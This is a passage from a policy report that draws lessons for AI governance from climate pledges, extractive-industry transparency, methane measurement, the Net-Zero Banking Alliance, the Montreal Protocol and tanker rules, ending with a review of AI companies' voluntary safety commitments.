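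An AI equivalent of INPO would also need a regulator it could turn to when a member ignored it, as INPO had the NRC. The US government's scrutiny of frontier models before release is voluntary, and no American agency licenses their developers. The European Union's AI Act allows regulators to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market, which could be expensive for the company, but the company could still train the model or use it internally in California.

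## Company pledges in oil, gas and climate policy

In energy and climate policy, governments and companies mostly choose their own targets, publish figures on their progress and rely on publicity rather than inspectors to hold each other accountable. Joining is easy because nobody has to accept a limit they did not choose. Nearly every government has joined such arrangements, along with about half of the world's oil and gas industry and, for a few years, most of the largest Western banks.

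### Pledge and review under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 is a treaty, but it lets each government decide how much to promise. Every five years, each member submits a target for greenhouse gas emissions, which should be more ambitious than its last. It reports on its progress every two years, and outside experts review the report. Members also meet every five years to assess whether the pledges together are enough. The treaty obliges a government to have a target and report on it, but not to meet it, and the treaty's compliance committee has to be "non-punitive".

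Negotiators settled for this arrangement, known as pledge and review, after binding targets had worked poorly. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011 when it was about to miss its target. Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement. A government that leaves risks only its reputation, because the agreement has no trade penalty like the one in the ozone treaty. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

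The Paris Agreement's goal is to keep warming well below 2°C and to aim for 1.5°C. When governments adopted it, the world was heading for 3–3.5°C of warming this century, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), a summary by a Dutch research agency. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projected 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if governments fully keep their latest pledges, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). UNEP now considers it impossible to avoid passing 1.5°C, so in its strictest scenario warming exceeds that level and returns to it by 2100.

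The table compares the pledges with the cuts UNEP thinks necessary, all measured from 2025 emissions. The figures come from the report's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments keep all their new pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Warming stays below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Warming returns to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

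In 2025 the world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Even if governments meet their pledges, including those that depend on foreign aid or other conditions, emissions in 2035 will be 6 billion tonnes above the path for limiting warming to 2°C and 16 billion above the path for 1.5°C.

It is hard to know how much of the improvement since 2015 is due to the agreement. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). UNEP sees evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, but solar and wind power also spread faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and many countries would have bought cheap solar panels without a treaty. Almost every country joined the agreement, so there are few non-members to compare them with.

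The evidence on whether members raise their ambition over time is clearer and less encouraging. PBL concluded that the pledges submitted by autumn 2025 had barely changed the projections. A separate assessment, Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), found that progress had essentially stalled for five years.

### Scientific panels on climate and AI

Measuring the gap between pledges and needs requires an agreed estimate of how emissions affect temperature. Governments get this estimate from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and UNEP set up in 1988. Hundreds of volunteer scientists assess published studies for the IPCC, which does no research of its own, and experts and governments comment on their drafts. Delegates from the 195 member governments then approve the summary line by line, while the scientists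 make sure it stays consistent with the full report.

This procedure makes it awkward for a government to dispute a finding in later negotiations, because its own delegates accepted the wording. It also gives oil exporters a chance to soften the summary, and it is slow. A full assessment takes five to seven years. UNEP's 2026 report had to replace the scenarios from the last one because they assumed cuts that governments never made.

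The UN General Assembly created a counterpart for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. In February 2026 it voted 117 to two to appoint the panel's 40 members for three-year terms, with the United States voting against. Members serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel's job is to assess existing research on civilian AI and summarize it every year for a new UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

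The panel's annual summary suits the speed of AI better than the IPCC's schedule. Governments do not negotiate its wording, but they have not committed themselves to its findings either. The US vote matters because most frontier AI companies are American. The panel also has less independent evidence than the IPCC. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide from a mountain in Hawaii without an oil company's permission, whereas much of the best evidence about frontier models comes from tests that companies run on unreleased systems, and the panel cannot compel them to share the results.

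A stronger panel could help governments agree about the risk, which is one of the five features in the first section's table, but it would not make them act on that agreement. The IPCC has had nearly four decades of influence, but the emissions gap is still large.

### Publishing both sides of a payment

Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, launched the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) in 2002 to make it harder for officials to steal oil and mining revenue. A company that disclosed its payments when others did not could face retaliation. When BP announced in 2001 that it would publish what it paid in Angola, the state oil company threatened to cancel BP's contracts. The EITI avoids this problem by enrolling countries. Once a country joins, every oil, gas and mining company making significant payments there has to report them, and the government reports what it received.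 An independent administrator compares the two, and a committee of officials, companies and campaigners oversees the process.

Suppose an oil company and a government report these amounts for one year, in millions of dollars:

| Payment | Company paid | Government received | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royalties | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Profit tax | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| Fee for signing the contract | 10 | 2 | 8 |
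| Total | 100 | 90 | 10 |

The administrator asks both sides for records. The $2 million turns out to be a tax payment that the company sent on 30 December and the treasury recorded in January. The company produces a bank receipt for the signing fee, showing that $8 million went to an account the treasury does not control. Auditors now know whom to question without anyone having inspected an oilfield.

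The matching royalties could still hide a larger loss. If the royalty was 10% and the company sold 10 million barrels to its own trading arm at $60 each, it would have paid $60 million. At a market price of $80, it should have paid $80 million. Both sets of books would show $60 million, so comparing them would not reveal the $20 million shortfall.

More than 50 countries have joined the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), including Nigeria, Norway and Kazakhstan. Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iran and China have not, though Chinese companies report their payments in member countries. Leaving has had few consequences. Azerbaijan withdrew in March 2017 after the EITI suspended it over its treatment of campaign groups, and seven months later the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development approved a $500 million loan for a pipeline to carry its gas. The United States also withdrew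 in 2017, after some large oil companies had declined to publish their American tax payments.

The EITI says its Nigerian audits covering 1999 to 2008 identified $9.8 billion owed to the government, which recovered $2.4 billion of it. The evidence of broader effects is mixed. Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues (2016) studied the first 16 countries to comply fully, using measures of governance and economic development from 1996 to 2014. On most measures, these countries did no better after complying than before, and no better than other countries. Elissaios Papyrakis and colleagues (2017) found that membership partly protected mineral-rich countries from the rise in corruption that usually accompanies mineral wealth. Governments choose whether to join, so both results may partly reflect differences between the governments that joined and those that didn't.

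The method could transfer to AI more easily than the results. A chip maker could report how many chips it sold to each company, and the companies could report how many they own. If a company reported fewer chips than it had bought, that would point to a hidden or resold cluster. But matching totals would not show what the chips were computing.

### From estimating methane to measuring it

Methane, the main component of natural gas, escapes from wells, pipes and tanks, and causes about a third of global warming. Oil and gas companies have traditionally estimated their leaks. For a site with 500 valves, a company might assume that each leaks 2 kg a day, and report a daily total of 1,000 kg. If somebody leaves a tank hatch open and another 4,000 kg escapes that day, the company still reports 1,000 kg, a fifth of the true figure.

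UNEP, the European Commission, the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) and 62 companies started the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0 in November 2020 to replace such estimates, according to OGMP 2.0. It succeeded a narrower scheme from 2014. Members set their own reduction targets but report on a common five-level scale. At the lower levels they use broad estimates or standard figures for each type of equipment. At Level 4 they measure individual sources, and at Level 5 they also measure the whole site, for instance from a drone, and reconcile the two totals. In the example above, the drone would measure 5,000 kg, and the company would have to look for the missing 4,000 kg.

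Members of the partnership have three years to reach the required standard at sites they operate and five years at sites they only partly own. The partnership had 164 members by November 2026, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *BM*. They produce around 45% of the world's oil and gas, but only 7% of world output had reached Level 5 in 2024, and current plans would raise that to about 28% by 2030, according to OGMP 2.0 (2026). The partnership's "Gold Standard" award covers a larger share of output because companies can earn it while still working towards Level 5. OGN News reported that 65 companies with 17% of world output had earned it.

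Members account for 99% of production in Norway, 97% in Qatar and 50% in the United States, but none in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait or Iran. A company that leaves loses the label and perhaps some customers who care about it.

Companies report that their Level 5 sites leak about 0.1% of the energy they produce, a tenth to a twentieth of the estimated industry average. This is weak evidence that membership reduces leaks, because the best-run sites probably reach Level 5 first and the companies supply the figure themselves. A fair test would track members and similar non-members from before the members joined, as King and Lenox did for chemical plants.

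Outside measurements show that the older estimates were unreliable. Between May 2024 and June 2025, MethaneSAT, a satellite that EDF operated, observed 45 regions that account for half of the world's onshore production. It found emissions 50% above official estimates on average, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Data from satellite tracking methane releases* (2026). But in regions that produce mainly oil, emissions were 30% below the official figures, according to MethaneSAT. Errors in both directions suggest that poor methods contributed, along with any dishonesty.

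An earlier aircraft survey covered 70% of onshore production in the mainland United States. It found methane emissions more than four times the Environmental Protection Agency's estimate and eight times the industry's own target, according to EDF's *New Data Show U.S. Oil & Gas Methane Emissions Over Four Times*. *Emissions dissonance* (Lepere, Maso and colleagues, 2025) compared satellite observations with individual companies' disclosures. Among companies that under-reported, observed greenhouse gas emissions were more than three times the reported ones, so this figure is not an industry average.

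These comparisons mostly test official inventories and ordinary company disclosures, so they cannot settle whether Level 5 reports are accurate. *Assessing OGMP 2.0-reported asset-level methane emissions using independent atmospheric measurements* (Stavropoulou, Lorente and colleagues, 2026) describes the first independent check of a Level 5 report. It compares a Wyoming gas field's report with measurements from two sets of flights. The field's operator, Jonah Energy, commissioned one of the two sets and employs one of the researchers. The check covers only one company, which volunteered, and companies that expect to fail such a check will be slower to volunteer.

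Detection of methane leaks has also improved much faster than repair. UNEP uses satellites to find very large leaks and alerts the governments and companies responsible, but companies usually face no consequences for ignoring an alert. According to IISD, only 12% of alerts received a response in 2025, even after company responses had increased more than tenfold. Pollution Online's *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (2026) reported that UNEP had sent over 5,000 alerts by June 2026, and that only ten countries were answering at least 80% of theirs.

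### The rise and fall of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 under UNEP's Finance Initiative. Members promised to bring the emissions they finance through loans and investments to net zero by 2050. Within 18 months of joining, each also had to set targets for 2030 or earlier and name the industries those targets covered. Banks reported their own progress. The alliance could remove a bank that failed to report, but it had no penalty for one that reported honestly and missed its target.

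By early 2024, more than 138 banks holding over 40% of the world's banking assets had joined. China's four largest banks never joined. Membership later peaked at nearly 150, according to Terra Daily.

*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) tested whether joining the alliance changed banks' behavior, using records of nearly all lending to companies in the euro area. Demand for loans differs between industries, so comparing banks' total lending would have been misleading. The paper therefore examined whether members cut lending to the industries they had targeted more than their other lending, and whether this extra cut was larger than at banks outside the alliance. If both groups cut oil lending by 20% and other lending by 5%, for example, the pledge would explain none of the 15-point difference.

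Members cut lending to targeted industries by 20% after 2018, but so did other banks, The Japan Times (2024) reported. The estimates rule out an additional cut by members of more than 2.6%. Members also financed no more renewable power than other banks. Some banks argue that they do more good by keeping polluting customers and pressing them to change, so Sastry and colleagues also examined the borrowers. Companies that depended on members were no more likely to set climate targets, and their verified emissions fell no faster. The banks still benefited, as their environmental and social ratings rose after they joined.

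*Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks' Climate Commitments* (Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result for three older initiatives. The data covered 59 lenders and nearly 40% of the world's syndicated loans (loans made jointly by several banks) between 2015 and 2022. Lending to high-emission industries fell both at banks that had signed the initiatives and at banks that hadn't, with no reliable difference between them.

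Other evidence is slightly more favourable to the alliance. Capera Romero and Artiga Gonzalez (2025), in *Cross-border Green Lending*, found that members made more international loans labelled green after joining, mainly in advanced economies. Conventional lending to green industries often fell substantially at the same time, so some of the increase may have been relabelling. The alliance was also young, and a target for 2030 might have affected lending later in the decade.

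The Net-Zero Banking Alliance closed on 3 October 2025, when it still had about 120 member banks, according to Trellis' *Net Zero Banking Alliance folds, marking a new phase for climate finance* (2025). Republicans in the US Congress had accused financial companies of "decarbonization collusion", and Texas had threatened legal action. The six largest American banks left between December 2024 and January 2025, after Donald Trump's election victory, and Canadian and Japanese banks followed. In April 2025 the remaining members replaced the requirement to align with 1.5°C with "well below 2°C", according to Market Forces' *NZBA waters down ambition amid worsening outlook* (2025), but banks kept leaving. The alliance's guidance remains available to any bank.

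A regime is in trouble when outsiders punish its members for belonging and they can leave without penalty. Banks lost little by leaving the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem found in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance* that departures and later arrivals had no significant effect on share prices, although founding members' shares fell by about 2% when they joined, which suggests that investors expected the promise to cost money. According to Trellis, every departing bank except Wells Fargo seemed to keep its own net-zero pledge. For an American bank in 2025, staying was probably riskier than leaving, because membership exposed it to lawsuits and hostile politicians.

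### What depended on law, buyers and outside measurement

Energy and climate policy is a weaker precedent for an industry-led model than it appears. The British government launched the EITI, and UN agencies convened the methane partnership and the banking alliance. Even when oil companies share supplies in an emergency, they rely on governments to protect them from competition law.

Companies' main voluntary contribution has been to technical standards. Oil and gas companies helped work out how to reconcile source and site measurements, and the first members of the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership (OGMP 2.0) accepted the extra work before any law required it. The European Union based its methane regulation on the partnership's framework, as OGMP 2.0 notes. As adopted in 2024, the regulation also requires importers to show, from 2027, that their suppliers measure methane to an equivalent standard.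 Producers in Qatar or Texas therefore have a commercial reason to measure their leaks even if their own governments don't require it.

Binding rules also seem to have reduced leaks on the New Mexico side of the Delaware Basin, a large oil and gas region that extends into Texas. MethaneSAT measurements showed that producers there, who face stricter state rules, released less methane per unit of energy than those on the Texas side. Geology and equipment may explain some of the difference. The European Union and Canada also now legally require many of their oil and mining companies to disclose payments to governments, whether or not the country they operate in belongs to the EITI.

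Methane is also an unusually easy case because companies could sell the gas they now leak. OGMP 2.0 estimates that available technology could prevent 75% of the industry's methane emissions by 2030, much of it at little or no net cost, so a company gains little by cheating. Pacing would cost an AI company far more, which makes it more like a bank turning away profitable borrowers. Many banks promised to do that, but the best available data show no sign that the promise changed their lending.

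A better use of the methane precedent would be to let AI companies develop methods for testing models and reporting incidents, then have governments or large customers require them. Hospitals, banks and defence ministries could refuse to buy from a developer that had not met the standard, as European gas importers may have to. But these customers would have to rely on an evaluator embedded in the developer, whereas European buyers can check a gas field from the air.

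## Treaties on ozone and tanker pollution

A government that cannot inspect a foreign factory can still refuse to import its products, and it can turn foreign ships away from its ports. Two treaties use this power to control private companies. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has almost eliminated the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The MARPOL convention, adopted in 1973 and strengthened in 1978, reduced the oil that tankers dump at sea. Governments wrote the rules for both treaties, and companies had to make different chemicals or build different ships.

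### Limits, a trade ban and a fund

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. By the 1980s companies used them in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Governments argued about limits for years without agreeing on any. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol.

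The protocol at first required rich countries to halve their production and consumption of the five main CFCs by 1998. It defines consumption as:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The Montreal Protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 consumes 70. It limits both production and consumption because a country could otherwise import whatever it stopped making or keep producing for export. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. If 30 of the 50 exported tonnes went to a country outside the treaty, the exporter's consumption would count as 100. Exporters therefore had a reason to persuade their customers' governments to join, as OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains.

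Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members. They also agreed to stop importing listed products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, from non-members. A non-member can avoid these bans by proving that it keeps to the limits, so the penalty depends on what a country does, not on whether it has signed.

The ozone treaty gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. Since 1990 a fund has also paid their additional cost of switching to other chemicals. Rich and poor countries have seven seats each on the fund's committee, and a contested decision needs a two-thirds majority of both groups. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the next three years, almost half of it unspent money from earlier rounds, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the protocol. The treaty's technical panel had estimated that poorer countries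 would need $1.23–1.69 billion (allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026)).

That panel includes engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals. They know which substitutes work and what they cost, but they may also have an interest in the answer. Governments make the final decision and do not always follow the panel. In 1997 the panel found no significant obstacle to applying the same tighter limits on methyl bromide, a pesticide, in rich and poor countries. Governments brought the rich countries' phase-out deadline forward to 2005 but gave poorer countries until 2015.

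Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers through an "adjustment", which binds all of them six months later without new ratification. They used adjustments to turn the original 50% cut in CFCs into a phase-out by the end of 1995 in rich countries and by 2010 elsewhere. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the protocol, but only 72 had ratified its 1992 amendment. An AI treaty could use the faster adjustment procedure to lower a limit on training compute as algorithms improved, though a government would have to accept in advance that other members might tighten its obligations.

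### Why DuPont changed sides

The American company DuPont was the world's largest CFC producer, with nearly a quarter of global capacity in the mid-1970s. For a decade it argued that the science was too uncertain to justify regulation. In September 1986 it announced its support for international limits, and in March 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs.

DuPont attributed the change to science. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, give more weight to commercial interests and the threat of regulation. CFCs had become a poor business. In the 1970s, American consumers turned against aerosols containing CFCs and the US government banned most of the rest, which left factories with spare capacity. CFC prices had barely kept up with inflation for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the skill to make them.

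However, the existence of substitutes cannot explain the timing. DuPont had identified several by the late 1970s but stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, because customers would not pay more while CFCs were available. Although the substitutes were expensive for DuPont's customers, adopting them would cost society little, since the refrigerant was only a small part of the price of a refrigerator. DuPont could sell them profitably only if governments restricted CFCs.

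By 1986 DuPont had good reason to expect governments to restrict CFCs. The ozone hole had alarmed the public, and officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency were calling for an immediate 85% cut in production. DuPont's environmental manager believed strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. The company had also seen American producers lose an estimated 20% of the world market when the United States alone banned CFCs in aerosols, while European companies kept selling them for spray cans. A treaty would bind those rivals too, and it would probably be milder than an American law. DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, whereas the agency wanted ten.

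The threat of US law therefore probably mattered most in 1986, while the prospect of selling substitutes made a treaty attractive rather than merely tolerable. The behaviour of European producers supports this. They knew the same science and had similar technical skills but faced less pressure at home, and at first they accepted only limits loose enough for production to keep growing. However, they also suspected that DuPont was ahead of them in developing substitutes, so weaker domestic pressure may not fully explain their position.

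Science had more influence on the second decision. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman told US senators that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts, according to Greenpeace's *Du Pont*. Later that month an international panel, which included a DuPont scientist, reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. DuPont announced its phase-out within a week. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the finding only sped up a change the company had begun in 1986.

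The phase-out was less profitable than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water, or redesigned their processes so the boards needed no cleaning. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and limited some of the substitutes, which also damaged ozone.

### When joining becomes worthwhile

A country outside the protocol would still benefit from everyone else's cuts, so each government had a reason to leave the cuts to others. The economist Scott Barrett argues that the trade ban changed this incentive. In an example with invented numbers, ten equal countries each decide whether to give up CFCs. Giving them up costs a country 4 and is worth 1 to each of the ten, including itself. Each country also earns 1 from trade with each of the other nine. The table shows what one country earns, depending on how many others have joined.

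| Others that have joined | Joins, no trade ban | Stays out, no trade ban | Joins, trade ban | Stays out, trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | −3 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 12 | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 15 | 18 | 15 | 9 |

Without a trade ban, a country always earns 3 more by staying out, so nobody joins and each country earns 9, although each would earn 15 if they all joined. With a ban, the better choice depends on how many others have joined. Once more than six have joined, a country loses more trade by staying out than it saves, so the remaining countries join too. With fewer than six, members leave. If there are only five, for example, each earns 5 but could earn 9 by leaving.

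Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, pairs the threat of sanctions with a minimum number of participants. The Montreal Protocol, for example, could come into force only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

Members must also be willing to carry out the threat of a trade ban, even though they would lose trade too. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that members of the ozone treaty would have been willing, because a ban also had a benefit for them. Without it, factories could have moved to non-member countries and exported CFCs back, undoing some of the members' cuts. Barrett notes that the threat alone was enough.

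South Korea is the clearest example. Its CFC production was growing fast and could probably have met all its needs, but it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, mostly to countries that might later have restricted goods made with CFCs. It joined the treaty in 1992. India and China, by contrast, made clear that they would join only if rich countries paid enough. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before members agreed to create the fund in 1990. The OECD concludes that the fund brought in India and China, and that the trade ban then gave almost everyone else a reason to follow.

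The ozone layer was also an easier problem than Barrett's model suggests. Researchers estimated that skin cancer would quadruple by 2100 without any limits. Replacing CFCs turned out to be fairly cheap, and far cheaper than cutting carbon dioxide under the Paris Agreement. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that the benefits were large enough to justify action by some influential countries even if they acted alone. A few governments could therefore start the process without waiting for the tipping point.

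### The return of CFC-11

Members had reported an end to CFC production by 2010. The amount of CFC-11 in the air should then have fallen faster, since only old foam and equipment should still have been leaking it, but by 2013 it was falling more slowly. Two scientific networks measure the gas at 13 remote sites, according to NOAA (2021), the US agency that runs one of them. Scientists know how quickly the atmosphere destroys CFC-11, so they could use these measurements to calculate emissions. In 2018 they announced that new production was the likely cause of the slowdown.

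They traced much of it through monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan. When a plume reached a station, researchers used wind records to trace it to its origin. Many of the plumes came from the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The stations also detected unexpected amounts of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12. Carbon tetrachloride is the raw material for CFC-11, and factories usually make CFC-12 alongside CFC-11. This suggested that somebody was making new CFC-11, not just releasing old stocks.

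| Period | World emissions of CFC-11, thousand tonnes a year | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7 |
| 2014–2017 | 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

China responded with inspections and stricter enforcement, and emissions fell about as quickly as they had risen. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* describes the emissions as the first known substantive violation of the treaty. Other governments could look for them without China's permission because the wind carried them beyond its borders.

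Still, five years passed between the first signs and an announcement, and because of gaps in the network, researchers never located the source of the remaining increase. Factories may have put between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of illegal CFC-11 into products, mostly foam that will leak for decades. The case also provides little evidence of how the treaty would handle a government determined to cheat, because the Chinese government gained almost nothing from companies that were breaking its own law and had little reason to protect them.

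Members have not closed the gaps in monitoring. The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 they failed to agree on arrangements for new stations, even though measurements of another controlled gas, HFC-23, still did not match what countries reported.

### Two rules for oil tankers

An empty tanker needs ballast to stay stable. For decades crews pumped seawater into the oily cargo tanks, then emptied the mixture into the sea before loading again. Governments tried to limit this by regulating the discharge, and by the late 1970s a tanker far from land could release up to 60 litres of oil per nautical mile. MARPOL's 1978 additions regulated the ships instead. Large new crude oil tankers had to have separate ballast tanks, so that the water never touched oil, and equipment for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water. Owners of large older tankers could choose between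 the two.

*Regime design matters* (Mitchell 1994) found that companies obeyed the equipment rule far more often than the discharge limits. This is unusually good evidence because both rules applied to the same countries over the same period, and companies could save a lot of money by breaking either. Differences between governments or industries therefore cannot easily explain the result.

Oil discharges were hard to prove. A crew could empty the tanks at night, hundreds of miles from land. A pilot who saw an oil slick behind a ship could not measure how many litres the ship had discharged per mile. Prosecution often depended on the country where the owner had registered the ship, and that country might have little interest in the case.

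Other companies would notice if a tanker's owner left out the ballast tanks. The shipbuilder had to design and build them. A classification society, a private body that certifies ships' construction, checked the plans and inspected the work. Insurers and lenders normally wanted that certification before they would cover or finance a ship. Inspectors in foreign ports could then ask for the ship's pollution certificate and, if something looked wrong, examine the tanks. They could detain a ship that failed, and each day of detention cost the owner money.

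A penalty deters a violation only if the expected loss exceeds the gain. In an invented example, a crew saves $20,000 by dumping oil and faces a 1% chance of a $100,000 fine. The expected loss is only $1,000, so dumping pays. The owner of a $60 million ship might save $5 million by leaving out its ballast tanks. But if there is a 90% chance that somebody refuses to certify the ship or admit it to port, which would halve its value, the expected loss is $27 million. An owner might therefore obey the equipment rule and still let the crew break the discharge limit. According to Mitchell's *Heterogeneities at Two Levels* (1994), the rules that worked did so by "preventing most violations and deterring the rest".

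The change also needed a powerful sponsor. Britain led the early efforts, but *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) describes how leadership passed to the United States, which cared more about the problem and had much more influence. In the 1970s, the United States threatened to impose its own equipment standards on tankers using American ports. Shipping companies could hardly ignore so large a market, and most preferred one international standard to several national ones.

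Equipment rules can fail when crews can bypass the equipment. Ships must filter the oily waste from their engine rooms before discharging it. In 2016 Princess Cruise Lines agreed to pay a $40 million penalty after engineers on one of its ships used a "magic pipe" to send waste around the filter. A newly hired engineer had reported it.

### Chips as tanker equipment

An AI treaty could copy the tanker rule by requiring chip makers to build safeguards into their products. A chip might report its location, keep a tamper-resistant record of large training runs, or run below full speed in a cluster above a certain size. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, so they could do the job that shipbuilders did. Lenders and insurers could ask data centres for a certificate showing that their chips complied.

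Tankers last 20 years or more, but the world's stock of AI chips is growing so fast that older chips soon make up a small share of it. If total computing power doubled every year, chips sold before the rule took effect would provide at most an eighth of the total three years later.

The comparison is weaker once the equipment is in use. Separate tanks keep ballast water clean whatever the crew intends, but a chip performs much the same arithmetic for a dangerous model as for a harmless one. A limit on cluster size would make very large training runs harder but would not stop dangerous work on smaller clusters. The owner also has the chip for years and could try to disable the safeguard, much as some ship crews fit a "magic pipe" to bypass pollution controls, but visiting inspectors could not see the change. A government's engineers would have a better chance of succeeding than a ship's crew.

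A tanker also has to keep visiting foreign ports, where inspectors can check it again. A chip may cross a border only once, and a data centre never does. Foreign inspectors would need the host government's permission to enter a data centre, whereas port inspectors don't need a foreign government's permission to board a tanker. The chip manufacturer could get around this by making each chip depend on a licence that it renewed every few months, but the country buying the chips would then depend on a foreign supplier's goodwill, which would give China even more reason to make its own.

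### A safer product and a closed market

DuPont's change of position suggests looking for AI companies that would gain from regulation. A developer that already spends heavily on testing would benefit from a law that made its rivals spend as much. Maxwell and Briscoe call alliances between environmentalists and companies that gain from regulation "coalitions of the green and the greedy". Such alliances are useful, but each company will favour a standard that suits its own products, as DuPont did when it defended the substitutes it planned to sell.

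Whether a safer product exists depends on the danger. A model that refuses to help design a biological weapon can still do almost everything ordinary customers want, so companies could sell it as a substitute for a less careful one. Testing might account for only a small part of its price, as refrigerant does in the price of a refrigerator. But if the danger is that very capable systems escape human control, the safer product may be a less capable model, and customers would notice the difference. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to control such systems, whereas DuPont had identified its main substitutes years before it supported a ban.

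A market-access condition for AI would also face a problem that arose in the ozone negotiations. Negotiators had considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. In 1993 the technical panel advised against this because the traces were often undetectable and testing for them would cost too much. Customs officers or regulators could similarly block a foreign company's AI model, but they could not reliably recognise a drug, chip design or piece of software that the model had helped create. The lack of a ban on goods made with CFCs did little harm to the ozone treaty because almost every country joined. A similar gap could matter much more in AI, where a company might make large profits from a model it never sold.

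Exclusion would probably put the most pressure on companies and smaller countries that depend on foreign customers, as South Korea's electronics industry did. It would probably put less pressure on the United States and China, because both have large home markets and Chinese companies give many of their models away. Both governments may also value AI for military reasons, and could subsidise a company that lost its foreign customers, as company C's government might in the first section's example.

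Trade bans would also hurt the countries that impose them. If European governments shut out leading American models, their own businesses would lose valuable tools, and the US government might retaliate. Barrett warns that trade penalties tend to become less credible as they become more severe, and that countries may regard them as illegitimate and start a trade war. A joint American and Chinese standard would avoid much of this, because few other countries could do without both suppliers. But if either the United States or China were reluctant to join, a trade ban would be unlikely to persuade it. India and China joined the ozone treaty because other countries offered them something they wanted, and an AI agreement might have to offer chips.

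## What AI companies have promised so far

No treaty limits how capable a frontier AI model may become. Since 2023 the companies that build these models have instead made public promises about safety, often at a government's invitation. The early promises covered testing and disclosure. In 2026 some company leaders also began to call for slower development.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined a year later. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company try to misuse new models before release, which is called red-teaming. They also promised to share information about dangers, protect the weights of unreleased models, let outsiders report flaws, label AI-generated content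 and publish what each model could and couldn't do. The last two commitments, which were too vague to break, were to research social risks and to apply AI to problems such as disease.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), using only what the companies had made public. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest, 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of them may protect their weights well without disclosing how, since the details could help attackers. But an outsider could not tell a company with good security from one with none, so the chance of catching a company that broke this commitment was close to zero.

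The next set of promises was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later, including the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that would name the dangers it considered intolerable and explain how it would test for them. A company might decide, for instance, that a model able to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon needs tighter security before release. Signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds in their frameworks.

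By late 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, had counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks, none of them Chinese. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and said it would release a final version within three months, but released it after six.

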